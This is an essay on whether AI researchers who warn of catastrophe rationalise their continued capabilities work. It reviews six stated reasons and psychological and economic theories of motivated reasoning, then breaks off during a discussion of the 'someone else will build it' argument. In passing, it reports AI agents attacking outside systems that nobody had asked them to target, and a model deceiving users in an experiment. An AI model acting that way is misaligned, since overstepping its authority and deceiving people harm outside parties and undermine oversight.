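# Rationalisation among AI researchers: why people who advance AI capabilities may believe their work is beneficial

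## The question and the reasons researchers give

Many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, yet they keep building it. Some outsiders suspect that the reasons they give are rationalisations. A rationalisation is a reason that a person adopts or keeps because it permits what they want to do, while believing that the reason is what motivates them. The suspicion is hard to test because a rationalisation can be worded exactly like a sound argument.

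In September 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) contrasted AI developers' warnings with their continued work in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had backed plans to slow development. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had signed a letter about a "real risk" that AI development could outrun human control. Thompson wrote that most of these people then "just go back to work" and announce faster progress in a tone close to bragging. He imagined a later species reading their essays and concluding that the writers were under the delusion that they had no choice. The same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon but stayed, published a reply. The resignation and reply brought the question of why people with such concerns continue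 the work to a mass audience.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected some risk estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20. Amodei gives 25 per cent, but for things going "really, really badly", which is broader than extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high". These are personal judgements, and Axios notes that people inside AI companies can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

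The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text, with 1,224 signatories, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). He included a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Well-known people signed at a higher rate. The puzzle is sharpest for people who fear a catastrophe and build AI anyway, and they include many leaders and an unknown share of everyone else. People who did not sign may think the danger is small, dislike open letters, or have never seen this one.

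### The work and the feared harms

Capabilities research is work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more, rather than making them safer. It includes pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and improving the algorithms that shape the model afterwards. Much of it happens at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models.

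Capabilities research is hard to separate from safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into "capabilities", "alignment capabilities" (new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (checking whether those ways work). The second category overlaps with the first. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models better behaved and also easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research and acknowledges that others in the field dispute this. A researcher who would like to think of a project as safety work can often do so.

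The gravest fears concern superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, and recursive self-improvement, the route to it in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The worry is that this process could run faster than anyone can understand or check it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems, but said of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet", as Scientific American recounted. By September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

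Some of the harms people fear from AI do not require superintelligence. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists terrorists using AI to build weapons, a state or company using it to seize power, and mass unemployment, along with AI systems that act on hostile aims of their own.

### Six reasons for carrying on

Six reasons recur when people who build AI explain their work. Four of the examples below come from Anthropic, which is easy to quote because it has explained itself at unusual length. Its share of the examples does not imply that its reasons are worse than its rivals'.

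1. *Someone else will build it.* "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," Amodei wrote in the January essay, adding that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. This is the replacement argument: one's own contribution does no harm because someone else would make it anyway. Its force depends on replaceability, the share of a worker's contribution that others would still make if that worker left.

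2. *Better us than a rival company or China.* Here the builder claims to make a difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and that a careful company can pull its competitors towards safer practice, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The essay concedes a cost: the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and being ahead also speeds up the field.

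3. *The benefits are enormous.* Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The September essay gives this a personal side: Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. A history like that can make a belief sincere, and it can also make a person want the belief to be true.

4. *Safety work needs access to frontier models.* Anthropic's *Core views* offers four arguments. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; one is Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles. Researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. *The Checklist*, a plan written from inside Anthropic, draws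 the practical consequence: a botched pretraining run or a missed advance in methods would threaten the safety work too. On this view capabilities research becomes a part of safety research. *Core views* admits the danger in that, and says the company must try not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

5. *The danger is remote, or others will fix it.* Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now building a company called AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun put that year's incidents of AI agents attacking outside systems down to leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test software, as Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reported. For someone who believes this there is no puzzle, since belief and work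 agree. The other version grants the danger and leaves it to the safety team or to later researchers.

6. *The technology is neutral and its users are responsible.* Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close to this when he called the issues "social and moral questions" and said that companies are simply trying to maximise revenue. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, quotes the remark. Schmidt hands the responsibility to society at large, which is not quite the same as handing it to users. Amodei's November essay rejects the premise: the risks, it argues, "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

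Some of these reasons are in tension. Someone who says that their absence would change nothing needs to explain how their presence can make AI safer. Reconciling the two requires a further claim about what a single company can affect, perhaps that it cannot change whether AI is developed but can change how.

### Four explanations of the same words

Rationalisation is a form of motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. In rationalisation, that conclusion excuses one's own conduct. Psychologists offer two accounts of what drives it. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's conduct, which a person can relieve by changing a belief. The second is moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people suspend their own moral standards for a particular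 act.

Three explanations compete with rationalisation. The simplest is that the reason is sound, or at least sincerely held. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger rejected the idea that the companies' warnings are a publicity stunt. The worries are decades old and predate both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Krueger thinks the chief executives are "desperate" for something to defuse a race they do not believe anyone can stop. This supports the view that their fear is sincere, but a person can be honest about that fear and still fool themselves about their reasons for building AI.

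A selection effect is a pattern in a group's beliefs that comes from who joins or leaves, rather than from anyone changing their mind. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because the company was known for some responsible practice. A company that hires this way will fill up with people who already thought it better for a careful company to lead, and an outsider who surveys the staff may wrongly conclude that they talked themselves into that belief.

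A researcher may also know about the harm and accept it, for the pay or because the work is interesting. Ethics Unwrapped repeats an exchange from *The New Yorker* with a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50 per cent. When someone asked how they could go on building it, the employee answered, "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car". Someone who says that is not rationalising, unless the joke is a way to avoid thinking about the danger.

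The four explanations predict different things when circumstances change.

| Explanation | Pay changes | The person changes employer | The stated reason fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Belief drifts towards whatever the better-paid work requires | Belief comes to suit the new employer after the move | Another reason takes its place and the work goes on |
| Sound or honestly held reason | Belief stays put | Belief stays put and helps to choose the employer | The person stops, or changes what they work on |
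| Selection effect | Each person's belief stays put; the group's average shifts as different people join and leave | The person held the belief before the move | People who relied on the reason leave and the rest stay |
| Knowing acceptance of harm | Belief in the harm stays put; the person follows the money | Belief in the harm stays put; the better offer explains the move | Nothing changes, because the reason did no work |

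Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. An honest person may change their mind after joining a frontier company because they can now see unreleased models and internal results, so a change of belief after a change of employer is at best suggestive of rationalisation. Staff may also be selected for beliefs they hold honestly. Selection doesn't show whether the beliefs people bring with them are correct, or how they formed them.

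Anthropic has said in advance what would make it stop, which looks like the kind of test the table calls for. *Core views* says that if safety turns out to be essentially unsolvable, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Amodei repeated the point in November 2026, saying that the company believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the trigger is a belief held by the people whose beliefs are in question. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and the threat from authoritarian states in the same sentence, so if one reason failed, two would remain.

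Amodei's change of position during 2026 shows how hard it is to identify rationalisation from one person's public statements. In January Amodei wrote in an essay that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", although export controls on chips could make a slight slowdown possible. In September Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, citing drastically faster progress since January and an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on outside targets, which nobody had asked for. An honest reasoner would revise a view on evidence like that. But Anthropic built frontier models both before and after the change, which someone who suspected rationalisation would also have expected.

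Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", in a post that the critic Newport quotes with alarm. This counts against the crudest version of the suspicion, that money makes people deny the danger, because senior staff presumably have the most money at stake and so should be the least worried. But it is one employee's impression, and it bears mainly on the fifth reason. It leaves open whether the same senior people are fooling themselves about why they in particular must build AI.

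### Motives and truth

Proof that a researcher believes in the benefits of AI because the belief pays well would not show that the belief is false. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without looking at the grounds for it, is the genetic fallacy.

In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor, for the habit of explaining why someone holds a mistaken belief without first showing that it is mistaken. His example is a person who believes they have a large bank balance. The belief may be wishful thinking, but studying the person's psychology won't reveal whether the money is there. To find out, you have to "work through the sum yourself" (quoted in Futility Closet, 2023). If the sum turns out wrong, it makes sense to ask what led the person astray. Lewis also says that the Bulverist attributes the other side's beliefs entirely to causes and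 their own side's entirely to reasons, according to a line quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017).

People on both sides of the AI dispute have interests that critics can use to dismiss their claims. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Those harms may well deserve more attention, but the executives' wealth does not settle whether the larger danger is real. Similarly, LeCun, who dismisses the danger, is building an AI company, but that is no evidence that he is wrong about sandboxes.

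A motive justifies trusting the speaker's word less, as an example with invented numbers shows. A listener starts at even odds on whether some line of research is beneficial. A disinterested expert would endorse it 80 per cent of the time if it is beneficial and 20 per cent of the time if it is not, so that expert's endorsement raises the listener's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. An expert with shares in the company would endorse it 95 per cent of the time if it is beneficial and 76 per cent of the time if it is not, so that endorsement raises the estimate only to about 56 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.76) ≈ 0.56). An endorsement from an expert who would endorse the research whether or not it is beneficial leaves the estimate at 50 per cent. The estimate never falls below 50 per cent in these cases, because a motive can make an endorsement uninformative but cannot make it evidence of harm.

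The discount applies to testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker's honesty and judgement. An argument whose steps the listener can check requires much less trust. For example, other researchers can test a claim that a safety method fails on small models, regardless of who made it. It is harder for them to check a chief executive's assurance that the company would stop if it came to believe AI was unsafe.

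In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concludes that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. This conclusion is about whom to trust with the decision, and it does not affect the case for slowing down.

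## Theories of how motives shape beliefs

Psychologists and economists have described in some detail how motives could produce beliefs, though having a motive to believe something does not prove the belief false. Their theories differ over what a person is protecting: a conclusion they want to reach, a good opinion of themselves, a career built on past choices, or peace of mind among colleagues who are all doing the same thing.

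The theories are easier to compare using an invented researcher, Dana, who trains language models at a frontier AI company and loves the work. She reads an argument that this work is dangerous: companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, nobody knows how to make such systems' goals match people's, and each improvement like Dana's brings those systems closer. She would much rather the argument were wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has described being in a similar position.

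### Building a case for the wanted conclusion

Dana cannot simply decide that the argument is wrong. According to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), people reach a conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer". Their motive affects which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind as they build it.

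The bias may begin with the question a person asks. Dana asks herself what is wrong with the argument, rather than what would follow if it were right. People who test an idea tend to look for instances that fit it, even when they have no stake in the answer, so Kunda suggests that the motive may do little more than determine which idea they test. Dana then remembers warnings about earlier models that did not come true. She also knows of abilities that appeared years before experts expected them, but she does not think of them.

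The researcher uses what she has recalled to build a theory she did not have that morning. She reasons that because models learn from human writing, they will probably pick up human values along with the grammar.

Dana also scrutinises evidence unevenly. The argument cites an experiment in which a model deceived its users, and she notices that the experimenters tried only a handful of prompts. She would have overlooked the same weakness in an experiment with a reassuring result. Her objection may be fair, but she is biased in when she raises it. She still feels objective because she doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that in a different job she might have justified the opposite conclusion.

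According to Kunda, people accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it, so a motive usually shifts a belief without overturning it. An engineer who badly wants a bridge to stand cannot reason away a crack in it. Arguments about superintelligence concern machines that do not exist yet, and experts disagree about which past cases are comparable. Dana therefore has far more room than the engineer to reach a preferred conclusion, but so does someone who wants the argument to be right.

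Thinking hard does not protect people from motivated reasoning. Kunda cites a study of the debate over the legal drinking age in which people with more at stake thought more about both sides and were also more partisan. The length and sophistication of an AI executive's essay are therefore weak evidence about whether the writer started from the conclusion.

Critics in the 1970s objected that self-serving beliefs can arise without a motive. People also dismiss arguments that clash with what they already believe, and an AI researcher who has watched models make silly mistakes for ten years has some grounds for doubting that they will soon outwit anyone. Kunda responded by separating people's stake in a conclusion from their prior beliefs. In one study, heavy coffee drinkers doubted an article about caffeine's dangers to women only if they were women. AI researchers are harder to study in this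 way because those with the most to lose from arguments that AI is dangerous also tend to know the most about it.

Psychologists still build on Kunda's account. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) list how to tell motivated reasoning from other sources of bias as one of the field's open questions. They think identity is probably the main factor in when it occurs. The more central a belief is to a person's identity, the more strongly the person will defend it. Bad news about coffee may bother people more because they think of themselves as coffee drinkers than because it spoils the taste. If that is right, Dana's beliefs about her work may depend less on her salary than on having seen herself since university as someone who builds useful things.

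Hutmacher and colleagues also discuss a distinction between surface attitudes and the broader commitments under them. Dana's view of one safety experiment is a surface attitude, and her conviction that technology makes life better is a broader commitment. New evidence about the experiment might change her view of it but not her conviction, and she would then soon find another reason to feel reassured. Critics of the distinction point out that people with the same worldview often disagree about particular questions. For example, many people who love technology are frightened of superintelligence.

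### Relieving the discomfort

Kunda's account starts from a person who already wants a conclusion. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, offers a reason why Dana would want hers so urgently. "I am a decent person" and "my work may help to kill a great many people" sit badly together, and the discomfort pushes her to change something. She has several ways out:

- She can change her conduct, by resigning or moving to safety research.
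- She can change her belief about the danger: "If it goes wrong, we'll switch it off."
- She can add a belief that reconciles the other two: "It's better that careful people get there first."
- She can play the conflict down: "Every important technology has had its risks."

If Dana resigned, she would lose her income and work she loves. The other three options would demand very little of her, so it would not be surprising if most people chose one of them. The reasons that AI researchers commonly give for carrying on all fit somewhere on the list. This is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it looks, because any reason for carrying on would fit, including a correct one.

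Later psychologists narrowed the theory. Kunda reviews evidence that clashing beliefs cause discomfort only when people freely choose to do something whose bad consequences they could foresee, and so have reason to think themselves wicked or foolish. Researchers can therefore also avoid this discomfort by believing that the AI race leaves them no choice.

People can also restore their good opinion of themselves by unrelated means, and participants who had the chance to do so in experiments no longer changed their attitudes. Dana might sign an open letter or promise part of her shares to charity, then continue her work while still believing it is dangerous. This is speculation, but it would explain why some people describe the danger frankly and keep building, which a theory of simple denial cannot explain. The idea is hard to test because someone who feels no guilt might sign the same letter.

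The experiments have a mixed record in replication, and where attitudes did change, they moved only part of the way towards matching people's behaviour. People who had publicly endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than others were, but they still opposed it. By analogy, if Dana first put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, her estimate might drift down to 10 per cent, which would still alarm most people.

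### Switching off one's own standards

Festinger's theory doesn't specify what Dana will tell herself. Albert Bandura's account of moral disengagement is more specific and lists eight mechanisms by which people avoid the self-condemnation that ordinarily keeps them from doing what they think is wrong. Dana could use these mechanisms at work and still be scrupulous about her taxes and her friendships. The AI examples in the table are invented.

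| Mechanism | How it works | What an AI researcher might say or do | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The act serves a worthy end | "This model will help to cure cancer" | Good |
| Euphemistic labelling | A mild name hides what the act is | Files a project that mainly makes models more capable under "alignment" | Good |
| Advantageous comparison | Worse conduct elsewhere makes one's own look small | "At least we test ours before release" | Good |
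| Displacement of responsibility | An authority, or the situation, carries the blame | "The board decides what we build" | Good |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people take part that nobody feels responsible | "I only work on the data" | Good |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | The person avoids, plays down or disputes evidence of harm | Never opens the safety team's reports | Partial: the worst harms have not happened, so doubt can be honest |
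| Dehumanisation | The victims seem less than human | "We're only clever apes anyway" | Poor: the victims would include the speaker's own children |
| Blaming the victims | The victims brought it on themselves | "People who fall for a chatbot scam should know better" | Poor for extinction, better for everyday misuse |

Bandura's theory most naturally applies when one group harms another. A soldier or a tobacco executive can regard the victims as other people, but a researcher who contributes to human extinction dies with everyone else. This is why the last two mechanisms fit badly. It may also be why this kind of wrongdoing, if it is wrongdoing, feels unlike the usual kinds.

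None of the eight mechanisms quite captures the replacement argument, which is that someone else would do the work if the researcher didn't. Displacement shifts the blame to whoever gave the order, and diffusion spreads it across a group. A researcher who makes the replacement argument can accept full responsibility for the act and claim only that it makes no difference. The closest mechanism is the distortion of consequences, but whether the act makes a difference is a factual question, and the researcher may be right about it.

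A more general difficulty is that moral disengagement requires the act to breach the person's *own* standards. If Dana has thought it over and believes that a small chance of disaster is worth a large chance of curing most diseases, then "this model will help to cure cancer" is simply her view. A questionnaire that measured how often AI staff agree with sentences like those in the table would count her along with the people who are fooling themselves.

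Thilo Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, applied Bandura's idea to the ethics of AI work. The paper's main claim is that ethical principles have had little effect on AI developers because the people who wrote them ignored the psychology of those meant to follow them. Hagendorff lists six techniques of moral disengagement: appealing to a higher end, shifting definitions of what is ethical, using euphemisms, handing responsibility to a larger group, pointing to other people's wrongs, and avoiding information about harm. The list omits dehumanisation and blaming the victims, the two worst fits in the table. Hagendorff gives no case of an AI developer using any of the six, so the list suggests where one might look for moral disengagement but doesn't show that it happens. Interview studies are better evidence that it does, since some developers in them pass responsibility to others.

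The paper gives more specific examples of related biases, such as a developer blaming colleagues for an application's errors, or valuing safety highly while accepting a rushed release. Hagendorff also points out that many technical solutions already exist for the principles that ethics codes mention most often, such as fairness, privacy and explainability. From this, Hagendorff concludes that the codes mostly reaffirm what developers were already doing, just as people often act first and find moral reasons afterwards. This suspicion is reasonable, but people drafting a code in good faith would also emphasise problems they know how to solve.

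### Beliefs as assets

Bandura assumed that people know their own standards and find ways round them. In *Identity, morals, and taboos* (2011), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole instead assume that people are partly unsure what they value. In their model, people infer their values from their past choices, much as they would infer a stranger's. Dana spent six years on a doctorate and has spent five at the company, so she concludes that she must care deeply about this work and that it must deserve her care.

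Dana's belief in the work is now an asset. She has invested in it, it gives her self-respect, and she will give up something to protect it. Tirole and Bénabou's *Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, an earlier version of the paper, lists a career among the things that raise the stakes, because the more of it a person has built up, the more depends on seeing it as valuable. This can lead to escalating commitment. When the argument about danger shakes her belief, Dana may respond by working longer hours, because the extra effort is further proof to herself that the work matters.

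People can also protect beliefs about a group they belong to in this way. Bénabou and Tirole (2011), in *Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, a set of slides on the paper, include the value a person places on their firm or peers among these beliefs. If Dana joined her company because she thought it was the responsible one, criticism of its safety record threatens her opinion of both the company and her own judgement.

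Some beliefs are so fragile that people protect them by refusing to think about certain questions. In the model, taboos on even considering a trade-off arise to protect the belief that something is priceless. If a colleague asked Dana what chance of catastrophe would make her resign, and she found the question distasteful and changed the subject, that would be weak evidence of a protected belief. It would be weak because people also refuse to discuss what bribe they would take, and nobody thinks worse of them for it.

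The theory gains no support from finding that long-serving staff are calm about AI's dangers, or that they are worried, because it can accommodate both. It seems to imply that these staff should be the least worried, since they have the most invested, though Samuel Marks's impression at Anthropic was that more senior staff were more concerned. But the belief that the theory treats as an asset is that the work is worthwhile, and a grave danger can make that belief more valuable. If humanity's survival is at stake, helping a careful company stay in front may be the most important job in the world.

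### When denial spreads

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asked when one person's denial makes denial more attractive to others. In the model, everyone in a group gets the same news about a joint venture. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop work, or deny it and carry on. Denial can mean straining not to think about the news or taking trouble to avoid people who mention it, and it leads to mistaken effort. But it also lets the person look forward to a pleasant future, and Bénabou assumes that people value hope for its own sake.

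Whether denial spreads among colleagues depends on how each person's denial affects the others. Suppose the venture is worth pursuing even when the news is bad, like an ordinary product that will sell less well than planned. Each colleague who keeps working then improves Dana's prospects and makes the truth easier to accept, so denial limits itself. If the venture does damage when the news is bad, each colleague who keeps working makes the truth more frightening, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

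An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Dana and nine colleagues have read in an internal report that the system they are building is dangerous. Anyone who accepts the danger stops work and suffers 1 unit of dread for each colleague who carries on. Anyone who denies it carries on and feels no dread, but suffers a fixed 4 units of strain from the denial.

| Colleagues carrying on | Dread from facing the truth | Cost of denial | What pays |
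|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Facing the truth |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Facing the truth |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | Denial |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | Denial |

If Dana sees three colleagues carrying on, she does better to face the truth and stop. That makes stopping easier for the others, and the group moves towards a state in which nobody carries on. If she sees seven, she does better to deny the truth and carry on, and the group moves towards a state in which all ten do the same. In either state, nobody gains by being the only one to change. A lone denier in a group that has stopped would lose 4 units and escape no dread, while a lone realist in a group that carries on would avoid that loss but take on 9 units of dread. The ten people have the same characters and information in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because of how many were carrying on at the start. This calculation leaves out the losses from the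 deniers' own mistaken work, which Bénabou includes.

The full model gives a condition for when a group can settle in either state. Let G be the value of the venture if the news is good, B the damage if it is bad, q the chance of good news that everyone assumed at the outset, and d the share of each person's fate that depends on the others. For people who care about hope to a certain middling degree, both states are possible when

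(1 − q) × (G + B) < d × B.

If G and B are both 10 and people began 90 per cent confident, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the condition holds whenever d, the share of each person's outcome that depends on the others, is more than a fifth. If they began at even odds, the left side is 10, and the condition can never hold because d is always less than 1. A group is most exposed to this trap when its members start out optimistic and their outcomes depend heavily on one another.

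Bénabou expects collective denial most in ventures that use new and complex technology, with a profitable upside and a small chance of disaster, and among people who cannot easily get out. They may hold company shares or have skills that are worth little elsewhere. Leaving may also fail to protect them from the harm, as in Bénabou's example of global warming. Frontier AI companies fit this description well. If Dana resigns, she will still have to live with whatever her former colleagues and rival companies build.

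That match is only a resemblance, and Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm. The supporting evidence comes from case studies and official inquiries, which describe similar patterns of denial at NASA, financial regulators and banks. Enron's employees kept an average of 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in Enron shares, and most never moved that money out. Before the 2008 crash, mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. Managers who knew the truth and were cheating their customers would have been unlikely to do so. But managers who were honestly mistaken would have bought houses too, so the financial cases are better evidence against cynicism than for denial.

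The model implies that campaigners' warnings about AI risk can backfire. A more frightening report can make a group more realistic, because mistaken work would do more harm. But if members' outcomes depend heavily on one another, or they started out very confident, worse news can push a realistic group into denial. Leaders' decisions affect subordinates far more than the reverse, so both realism and denial pass down the hierarchy. If an AI company's staff grew more worried soon after its chief executive did, that would fit the model, but the staff might also have reasonably assumed that the chief executive had seen more of the evidence. Bénabou's model excludes this kind of learning by assuming that everyone has the same information, which is not true of any real company.

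The larger problem in applying the model to AI is that people in the model who accept the bad news stop work. Evan Hubinger accepts that AI could be catastrophic, says so in public and stays at Anthropic. He fits the model only if the bad news that a frontier company's staff deny is narrower than "AI is dangerous". That news might be that having a careful company at the frontier does not make the race any safer. This would be painful for someone who had joined to make the race safer, and more painful with each colleague who still believed the company was doing so.

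### AI as humanity's rightful heir

Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be no tragedy if it did. Most justifications for building AI assume that human extinction would be terrible, but successionists reject this assumption. Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. If Dana came to agree, the argument that frightened her would lose its force, even if she still accepted all its predictions.

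In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that successionism spreads largely because it relieves discomfort about AI. In Kulveit's account, ideas compete for believers. People keep recombining old ideas, and the combinations that ease a widespread discomfort spread, whether or not they are true. People who advance AI want to see themselves as heroes but know the argument that they are endangering everyone, which Kulveit calls the builder's dilemma. Other people grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear being on the losing side of history, or cannot reconcile the danger with a lifelong belief in progress. An idea that made AI builders heroes, put them on the winning side and promised a good future would relieve all of these discomforts.

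Successionism draws on ideas that already existed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, called future machines humanity's "mind children" decades ago. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals taught people to be suspicious of favouring their own kind, and a successionist can present loyalty to humanity as one more prejudice. Kulveit describes successionism as a less common outcome than familiar justifications such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks).

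Kulveit supports this with quotations from prominent people, which show that the ideas exist but not why anyone holds them. The essay also claims that the discomfort is stronger the closer a person is to AI development, and a survey could test this by checking whether successionism is more common among people who are closer. Even if it is, the reason might be that people who found the idea attractive went into AI because of it.

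Readers raised serious objections to the essay. One said that an author could write much the same piece about belief in AI *risk*. Another, who worries about AI, wondered whether a very high estimate of doom was the comfortable belief, since it makes failure nobody's fault. Kulveit replied that the ideas around AI doom might deserve similar treatment. Another reader suspected that many successionists had never felt the fear that their view supposedly relieves. A sympathiser said they did not work in AI, which rules out the builder's dilemma in their case but not the other four sources of discomfort.

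Kulveit's best reply was that successionism needs a special explanation, because it doesn't help anyone predict or build anything and almost no philosophers endorse it. But bad arguments often persuade people who don't need comforting. Successionism is also a strange choice for someone who wants a clear conscience, since most people find it appalling and "better us than them" would justify the work with far less trouble.

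In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that many influential people at AI companies are drawn to total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the greatest sum of well-being. The theory gives no extra weight to being human. If AIs can feel, and can turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, then under this theory a universe full of blissful AIs is better than one with people in it. Hendrycks fears that someone who reasons this way would accept a risk of human extinction to keep that future possible.

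Kulveit thinks the work produces the belief, whereas Hendrycks thinks people already held the belief when they started the work and hired others who shared it, which is a selection effect. Hendrycks's essay calls these convictions "sincerely held" and describes a danger that comes from that sincerity.

The evidence that they hold such views is thin. Hendrycks relies partly on the impressions of one person, Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also cites two marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. But effective altruists have spent years and a great deal of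 money trying to prevent human extinction, so membership is poor evidence of indifference to it. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people named would endorse extinction.

A sincere successionist should behave differently from someone who adopted the idea for comfort. Sincere successionists want a *worthy* heir, so an AI that felt nothing, or that filled the galaxy with something pointless, would be as great a disaster for them as for anyone else. They should therefore want to know whether AI systems are conscious, care a great deal about alignment, and accept years of delay to get the succession right. Someone who only needs permission to carry on working can accept whatever the industry produces. Kulveit says that successionists tend to avoid questions such as what would make an AI morally valuable. This is the strongest evidence of rationalisation in either essay, although it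 is Kulveit's impression of opponents, and sincere people may also neglect such questions through carelessness.

What someone gives up for a belief is also a clue to why they hold it. According to AI Frontiers, Michael Druggan, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted successionist opinions under their own name and soon afterwards announced that they no longer worked there because of the posts. If the purpose of Druggan's belief had been to let them go on building AI, keeping quiet about it would have served that purpose better.

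## The argument that someone else will build it

Unlike successionists, a researcher who relies on the replacement argument can agree that human extinction would be a disaster. They can deny only that their own work makes it more likely, on the grounds that someone else would do the same work anyway. That claim depends largely on facts about hiring, competition and politics, so outsiders can check it better than most of the other reasons.

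Elon Musk gave a simple version of this argument in June 2025. He had held back from AI and robotics for fear of making the *Terminator* films come true, then decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that it was better to be a participant than a spectator. The remark appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even if Musk was right, this only answers the objection that his work would do harm. Work that makes no difference also does no good, so he needed another reason to do it, which seems to have been a wish to take part.

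### George the chemist

Philosophers argued about this excuse in the 1970s in connection with chemical weapons. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, a new chemistry PhD who cannot find a job. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. When George objects to such research, the older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the post will go to a keener chemist who would advance the work faster.

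Under utilitarianism, in which only total happiness counts, George should obviously take the job. Williams disagreed, arguing that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments on which he has built his life. Asking him to drop it because of what another chemist would do is, Williams wrote, an attack on his integrity, because it treats him as a mere channel for turning everyone's projects into the best available result.

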